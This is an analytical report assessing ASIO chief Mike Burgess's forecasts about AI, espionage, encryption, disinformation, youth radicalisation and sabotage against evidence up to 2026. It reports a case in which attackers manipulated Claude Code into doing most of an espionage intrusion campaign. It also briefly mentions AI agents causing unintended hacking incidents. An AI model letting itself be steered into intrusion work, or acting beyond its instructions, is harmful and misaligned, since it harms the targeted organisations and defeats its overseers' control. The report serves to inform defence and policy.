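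More information about a person did not always help. In the German study, employees with the longest profiles clicked on only 6.3 per cent of the personalised AI emails, hardly more than the 5.5 per cent for generic emails sent to similar people. When the models had a lot of material, their emails tended to drift away from the specific facts. *Engineered Persuasion* (Francia, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) asked 180 American workers to judge AI-written phishing emails that they knew were fake. The share of responses in which workers said they would open the link rose from 31.9 per cent when the email used only their workplace to 43.0 per cent when the AI also had details such as a colleague's name and a shared project. But wrong details made people suspicious, as when an email asked someone who never wrote lesson plans to fetch them.

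Burgess's advice to say less online still holds. A profile that mentions a security clearance is dangerous mainly because spies can use it to find people to approach, whether or not it helps them write a better message.

These experiments support the forecast that AI would make tailored approaches cheap and somewhat more effective. They provide much less evidence about how many people would go on to betray secrets, because clicking a link takes a moment, whereas the A-team needed its targets to keep talking, accept money and perhaps travel. They also can't show whether any foreign service had adopted the technique.

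### ASIO's own use of AI

Burgess said the best defence against an adversary's AI was possibly AI. ASIO used it to search large volumes of data for "worrying patterns and relationships", which it could find in minutes or hours instead of weeks or months. He said AI assisted ASIO's staff and did not replace them, and that the process would "always be human-led".

The office of the Inspector-General of Intelligence and Security had just finished questioning six intelligence agencies, including ASIO, about their use of AI, in an inquiry that ran from January to April 2024. The Inspector-General's report, *Preliminary Inquiry* (Jessup, 2024), found no concerns about legality, propriety or human rights. It also found that no agency was using AI to act or decide on its own, though a few wanted to explore more autonomous systems. It recommended that agencies keep improving their rules for AI, make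 their systems easier to audit, and work with policymakers so that new AI laws don't rule out legitimate intelligence work. The inquiry supports Burgess's account, but it relied on written questions and follow-up discussions and was not a technical audit.

"Human-led" also leaves much unspecified. A committee of the Parliament of Australia reported in November 2024 that ASIO had published seven principles for AI. One is that the growth of data forces ASIO to "delegate some routine, large-scale tasks to AI", with humans accountable for decisions. If software picks out 50 messages from a million, an officer can judge those 50 carefully and still never learn what the software missed. Jessup raised the related risk that people may rely too heavily on a machine's output. The committee is supposed to receive a briefing on the agencies' AI at least once a year, but the public cannot see how often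 ASIO's systems make mistakes. AI has advanced a great deal since 2024, but ASIO's transparency statement, reviewed in February 2026, describes the delegation of tasks in the same words (ASIO, 2026).

### The appeal for access to encrypted messages

Most of the April address was about encryption. Burgess's new figure for the share of priority cases damaged by encryption was "virtually 100%", and he applied it to counter-espionage as well as counter-terrorism.

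Burgess wanted technology companies to build a way to carry out warrants against particular suspects. He said he wanted no new laws, powers or money, and did not want to abolish end-to-end encryption. Curtis reports in *Encryption hampers ASIO and police operations and tech companies won't talk* that, according to Burgess, companies often replied that their designs made help impossible. He wanted to talk to them before they introduced such designs.

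Burgess gave two examples. In the first, ASIO was spending "significant resources" on watching Australians in an encrypted neo-Nazi chat group that discussed how to start a race war. In the second, ASIO suspected that Islamic State supporters abroad were encouraging an Australian to carry out an attack. It eventually confirmed this through surveillance and human sources, but the work was slow and dangerous. Burgess argued that quicker access could have saved lives if the man had been planning an attack. The case supports his point about speed and resources, though it also shows that ASIO could still investigate despite encryption. He added that when ASIO cannot read messages, it sometimes has to use more intrusive measures, such as searching a home.

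The main objection is technical. A company that cannot read its users' messages would have to change its app to help ASIO, perhaps so that it could secretly add an investigator to a conversation or copy messages from a suspect's phone. Because the suspect uses the same app as everyone else, the company would be building the capability for all its users even if a warrant named only one. A criminal or foreign service that gained control of the mechanism could use it too. The security expert Bruce Schneier made this objection in September 2024, writing in *Australia Threatens to Force Companies to Break Encryption* that such targeted access would "put every other user at risk".

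Burgess replied, in remarks Schneier quotes, that lawful access need not create a back door or a systemic weakness. He said that if it did, that would be "a bad design", and that the companies employed clever people who could produce a secure one. Schneier dismissed this as telling engineers to "nerd harder". Burgess did not describe a design that would work, so experts had nothing specific to test. His own warnings about espionage make the objection more serious, because the private messages of Australian officials would be an obvious target for any foreign service that found a way in.

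By September Burgess was saying that he might soon go beyond persuasion and use the Assistance and Access Act to compel companies to help. It is unclear whether anyone had yet used the Act's strongest power, an order to build a new capability. Schneier wrote that the government apparently never had. Curtis reported that Kershaw had revealed in April that police had issued at least one compulsory order to help that year, but her description would also fit the Act's milder notices.

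The Act forbids orders that require a systemic weakness, so compulsion would not settle the technical dispute. Existing law may be enough if Burgess is right that a safe design exists, but he cannot order one if the experts are right that every design endangers other users.

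## 2025 and after: AI in the outlook to 2030, and what has happened since

Burgess stopped naming a principal concern in his assessment of 19 February 2025, a year after ranking espionage and foreign interference first. The assessment used declassified parts of ASIO's security outlook to 2030. For the outlook, the Futures Team drew on secret intelligence, public information and outside experts, and applied what Burgess called "structured analytical techniques". He did not specify which techniques. The phrase usually covers exercises such as writing competing scenarios or testing rival explanations against the same evidence, which help stop analysts from settling too early on the answer they expect.

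ASIO expected Australia's security environment to become "more dynamic, more diverse and more degraded". Burgess used "dynamic" to mean that the second half of the decade would probably bring more surprises than the first, which had included a pandemic and wars in Europe and the Middle East. "Diverse" referred to overlapping threats, such as a government hiring criminals to do its work. "Degraded" meant that a few authoritarian governments had become more willing to do serious harm, including killing their critics abroad.

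In June 2026 Burgess said of this forecast for the end of the decade that "we are already there", in the text that Gunaratna reprinted. Nobody else can check that claim, because he had never said how dynamic or degraded things would have to become. His more specific forecasts are easier to check. In 2025 he said that foreign states might use terrorism or criminal proxies in the coming years, and ASIO later traced arson attacks on Jewish sites to Iran, which had worked through a chain of intermediaries that included Australian criminals. ASIO had recognised the pattern correctly, but part of what it forecast had already happened, since one of those attacks, on the Adass Israel synagogue, took place in December 2024, two months before the speech.

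### No single security concern

Burgess said that three of the seven heads of security were "already flashing red": espionage, foreign interference and politically motivated violence. He said three more could join them within five years. He exempted only border integrity, which leaves communal violence, sabotage and attacks on the defence system.

Burgess called espionage and foreign interference "extreme" and expected them to intensify. They no longer ranked alone as the top threat because violence had risen, not because spying had declined. They had gained that position in 2022, when terrorism receded. Burgess said technology was "accelerating almost all the trends" he described, but that does little to explain why one threat caught up with another.

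The headings overlap in practice, which is a good reason to drop the ranking. A counter-intelligence team, for example, led the investigation of the Iranian arson attacks with help from counter-terrorism officers. But ASIO still has to decide where to send its people, and the public learns less about those decisions from "no single security concern" than it did from a ranking. In 2026 Burgess asked how an agency with limited resources should choose between major threats and answered that "you must deal with all of them". That is a reason not to neglect any threat, but it doesn't explain what happens when two urgent cases need the same surveillance team.

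By June 2026, two of the three additional threats had grown as Burgess expected, on his own account. He reported "surges of communal violence" and said that preparation for sabotage was increasing in scale and sophistication. The evidence on defence is less clear, because in 2024 he had already called Australia's military capabilities a top target for foreign spies.

### Personal data and espionage

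Government News headlined its report on the 2025 speech *AI will enhance espionage, says ASIO*, although Burgess mentioned AI in only three sentences. In the first, he said technology, "particularly Artificial Intelligence and deeper online pools of personal data", would enable espionage and foreign interference.

A foreign intelligence service can do more with AI and personal data together than with either alone. For example, a service might have a list of security clearance holders from a networking site, a stolen file of overdue loans and a travel company's bookings. With a million records, there are too many to compare by hand, but software that matches people across the three files could pick out a few dozen officials who are in debt and about to visit a country where the service can meet them safely. Ordinary database software can do some of this, but AI helps with messy data such as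 photographs, misspelt names and messages in several languages. A government could use the same method to find a dissident who has moved house.

Burgess later gave some evidence that foreign services were collecting the data. He told a forum of Australia's corporate regulator on 12 November 2025 that they were "aggressively targeting customer data" and had tried to buy access to sensitive personal data sets, according to Dougherty (2025), in *‘Everything, Everywhere, All at Once’*. McKay, in *Australia's top spy calls out China for sabotage threat*, reported his view that AI was already fuelling an increase in espionage. These reports give examples of hackers, buyers and a visiting academic who filmed a restricted laboratory, but none of a spy using AI.

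Better evidence came that month from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described an operation the company had found and stopped. According to SecureWorld's summary, *Anthropic* (2025), the attackers manipulated Claude Code, a programming tool, into doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work of breaking into networks, from reconnaissance to preparing stolen data for removal. They targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state-sponsored group was responsible.

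Anthropic could observe how the attackers used its model, so it was well placed to judge how much of the work they had automated. Its attribution of the campaign to a state is harder for outsiders to check. The percentage also doesn't measure how many of the break-ins succeeded. But if people did only 10 to 20 per cent of the work, the same number of hackers could in principle attempt five to ten times as many intrusions. That supports the forecast Burgess had made nine months earlier that AI would enable espionage, although his wording was broad enough to cover almost any use of AI by spies. The campaign more closely matches his remark in April 2024, published by ASIO, that AI would help adversaries target weaknesses in software.

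Online recruitment seems to have changed less, at least in the cases Burgess has made public. The supposed consultant in his 2026 speech paid an Australian official for two reports on relations with Pacific countries, then offered money for inside information on AUKUS. The A-team had used much the same method two years earlier. Burgess said foreign services were also using "less scaled but more sophisticated techniques" against AUKUS, but he did not say what they were. His 2024 forecast that AI would produce more personal approaches therefore remains untested in Australia.

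It is unclear whether espionage has intensified as forecast. Burgess called its level "extreme" in both 2025 and 2026, so his description does not show whether it rose in between. In a July 2025 lecture, he said that ASIO had disrupted 24 major espionage and foreign interference operations in three years and that espionage cost Australia at least A$12.5 billion a year (RNZ, 2025). Neither figure can be used to test the forecast, because the cost estimate is for 2023–24 and most of the three years came before the forecast was made.

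### Disinformation and deepfakes

In his second sentence about AI, Burgess said it would enable "disinformation and deep fakes" that spread false narratives, undermine facts and erode trust in institutions. A deepfake is audio, an image or video made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen. A fake recording of a minister can persuade people directly. It can also do harm after journalists expose it, because a minister caught on a real recording can then claim that it is fake too. Text is less dramatic but cheaper to produce, and a foreign service that once needed fluent English speakers can now generate thousands of plausible comments without them.

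On 4 November 2025, nine months after the forecast, Burgess returned to the subject in the Lowy Lecture, an annual address hosted by the Lowy Institute, a think tank in Sydney. He still spoke of AI's potential "to take online radicalisation and disinformation to entirely new levels", as quoted by Shvets and Scherer in *Australia's spy boss warned of a Russian threat*.

In his main example, ASIO had found links between pro-Russian influencers in Australia and a foreign media organisation that "almost certainly" took direction from Russian intelligence. The influencers hid the connection while posting inflammatory commentary on anti-immigration protests and pro-Palestinian marches. Many of the opinions could have been genuine. The deception was about who was behind the commentary, so software that detects deepfakes would not have caught it.

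The Lowy Institute's summary of the event, *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025), also lists a case in which an unidentified state created fake terrorist propaganda. The summary doesn't link the case to AI, though creating such propaganda would be an obvious use for it.

Burgess had warned that AI would help propagandists make disinformation. Research on Russian propaganda has found that AI can also pass on existing material. The Pravda network's websites republish content from Russian state media and Telegram channels in many languages. Shvets and Scherer report that CheckFirst, a Finnish company, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab have counted more than six million articles on the network. Several groups found that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, repeated some of this content. Chatbots draw on what is online, so a false claim that appears on thousands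 of pages can look well supported. CheckFirst could not establish that the network's owners had planned this.

None of this shows that AI has made foreign disinformation more effective in Australia. To test whether it has, researchers would need to know how many Australians saw a particular campaign and whether it changed what they believed or whom they trusted. Trust in institutions was already declining when Burgess made the forecast, so a further fall alone would prove little.

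### Algorithms and the radicalisation of minors

In the third sentence about AI, Burgess said that if technology stayed on its current path, extremist material would be easier to find and "AI-fuelled algorithms" would make it easier for that material to reach "vulnerable adolescent minds".

Social media services typically rank posts by predicting what each user will watch, share or answer. If a 14-year-old boy pauses on a violent clip, the system registers the pause and offers something similar, and if he watches that too, it offers more. This can happen even if the system has no way to recognise extremism and nobody at the company intends the result. He may soon be watching accounts that link the violence to an ideology, and a stranger in the comments may invite him to a private chat, where people can continue to radicalise him without the ranking system.

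Such systems were common long before 2025, so Burgess was forecasting that an existing effect would grow stronger. He also said that the first generation to spend all its formative years online was reaching a vulnerable age. That could produce more radicalised teenagers even if the algorithms never improved, which makes AI's contribution hard to isolate.

ASIO had reviewed its counter-terrorism cases since 2013, and Burgess gave several figures for the minors among them:

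- Their median age when ASIO first investigated them was "now 15".
- About 85 per cent were male.
- Fewer than 17 per cent were born overseas, and the median age at which those children arrived in Australia was four and a half.

He also said that almost all the potential terrorist matters ASIO investigated in 2024 involved minors, and that many of the minors in its cases had no coherent ideology "beyond an attraction to violence".

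These figures describe whom ASIO investigates and do not measure AI's effect. Burgess said "the young are getting younger", but he gave no earlier median. The median also covers only those under 18, and it could stay at 15 even if the number of minors under investigation doubled. The figures don't record what the minors watched or how they found it.

ASIO's methods also affect the figures. Its team of covert online officers will find more young extremists if it spends more time on the sites they use. In one case, the team found a 12-year-old American neo-Nazi who talked on a social networking site about livestreaming a school shooting. ASIO alerted its American counterpart, which intervened.

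Burgess's later remarks do not settle whether the forecast was right. In 2025 he said that radicalisation could take "days and weeks", and in 2026 that it was increasingly happening "in weeks", so his descriptions do not suggest that it has become faster. In 2026 he blamed social media for amplifying grievances and did not mention AI. The cases he cited from a single week included a 17-year-old with a bomb-making manual and a 15-year-old who wanted to blow up a school, but he did not say how either came across extremist material. A proper test of the forecast would compare similar teenagers with and without algorithmic feeds, or track what happened after a platform changed its system.

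### Sabotage from 2024 to 2026

ASIO believed the state scanning Australian networks in 2024 wanted lasting access and was not yet planning sabotage. To illustrate the harm sabotage could cause, Burgess recalled an accidental outage that disabled one telephone network for less than a day. Some people could not reach emergency services, and businesses could not process payments.

By February 2025 Burgess expected foreign governments to become more determined and better able to gain access to networks that they could disrupt later. He said hackers from at least one state were "almost certainly" mapping Australian systems to prepare for this. ASIO had also helped its American counterpart evict one such group from critical networks in the United States and shut down the group's access points elsewhere, including some in Australia. Burgess said Australia was "getting closer to the threshold for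 high-impact sabotage".

Burgess did not expressly tie sabotage to AI in either assessment, speaking only of cyber operations. He made the connection at the regulator's forum in November 2025, when he said that advances in technology, "including artificial intelligence", and a growing market in hacking tools and services made it easy for governments to get what they needed for sabotage.

He was more worried about their intentions. "Once access is gained", he said, what follows is "a matter of intent not capability" (Greene, *ASIO boss Mike Burgess issues Chinese hackers warning*). AI might help a government get into a power company's network sooner or more cheaply, but the decision to turn off the power would still be political.

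At the forum Burgess also said that Australia had reached the threshold for high-impact sabotage. He named two hacking groups that he said worked for Chinese intelligence and the Chinese military. Salt Typhoon had penetrated American telecommunications to spy, and Volt Typhoon had gained access to American infrastructure for possible sabotage. Chinese hackers had been probing Australian networks as well. Newswav's *Australia spy chief warns of sabotage risk as Chinese hackers probe telecoms* noted that China routinely denies hacking.

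According to SBS News' *$1 billion per incident*, Burgess cited an Australian Institute of Criminology estimate that one act of cyber-enabled sabotage could cost the economy $1.1 billion. The figure came from a model, and he described no such attack in Australia that could be used to check it.

The June 2026 assessment described the most serious Australian case so far. State-sponsored hackers had broken into the network of an unnamed critical infrastructure provider and stolen login details for active users, including the IT staff who protected the network. An intruder with a valid password can look like an ordinary employee, and so is hard to spot and harder to remove. ASIO identified the hackers and worked with the company to repair the damage, but the work was still going on when Burgess spoke. He said the hackers were mapping the network and keeping their access so that they could cripple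 it when they chose, but had not planted "digital dynamite".

The change since 2024 is partly in Burgess's wording. In 2024 he said that a state seeking lasting access was not planning sabotage, and in 2026 he called much the same behaviour "preparing for sabotage". But the 2026 hackers had got inside and taken passwords, while the 2024 example involved scanning from outside. This difference supports the forecast of more pre-positioning. He did not say that the hackers had used AI, so no public Australian case supports the November claim about AI and sabotage. His forecast that governments would become more willing to use their access also remains untested, because he has not reported any of them doing so in Australia.

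### The Signals Directorate's warning

Burgess mentioned AI once in the 2026 assessment, when he said that ASIO was "aggressively adopting new tools and techniques", including AI. He did not describe AI as a threat, but this is weak evidence that he had become less worried about it, because he gave the speech six months after the Bondi attack and spent much of it on terrorism.

Other Australian officials were giving AI more attention. Within a day of the speech, Insurance Business' *Australia's spy agency co-signs an urgent AI cyber warning* (2026) reported on a joint warning about AI-powered attacks. In September, Abigail Bradshaw, the head of the Australian Signals Directorate, said Australia had no formal early warning system for AI threats like the one it had for other cyber threats, according to Xinhua's *Australia missing early warning system for AI threats* (2026).

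In its annual cyber threat report on 27 October 2026, the Directorate, Burgess's former agency, made a stronger claim about AI than Burgess had in his own assessment four months earlier. It called AI an "unprecedented" threat and "the defining force in the cyber threat landscape over the past year", as The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026) reported. It said that criminals and state-sponsored hackers were using AI to find weaknesses faster and exploit them on a larger scale. The two agencies have different jobs, as the Directorate handles cyber security for the whole country, including crime, while ASIO investigates the threats listed in its Act.

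The Directorate issued more than 4,400 warnings about potentially malicious activity in the year, up 80 per cent from roughly 2,400. The total depends on how many attacks there are, how much the Directorate detects and how readily it sends a warning, and it doesn't show how many attacks involved AI. The report does support Burgess's general expectation that AI would make adversaries more capable. It offers less support on sabotage, because the Directorate said that state-sponsored hackers were mainly after sensitive or non-public information.

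The Directorate also warned of new threats from "the unintended actions of AI agents and model testing", after a series of hacking incidents involving models from OpenAI and Anthropic. In all his forecasts about espionage, disinformation and sabotage, Burgess assumed that a hostile government or extremist would be using the AI. He did not forecast that AI systems might cause security incidents without being told to.
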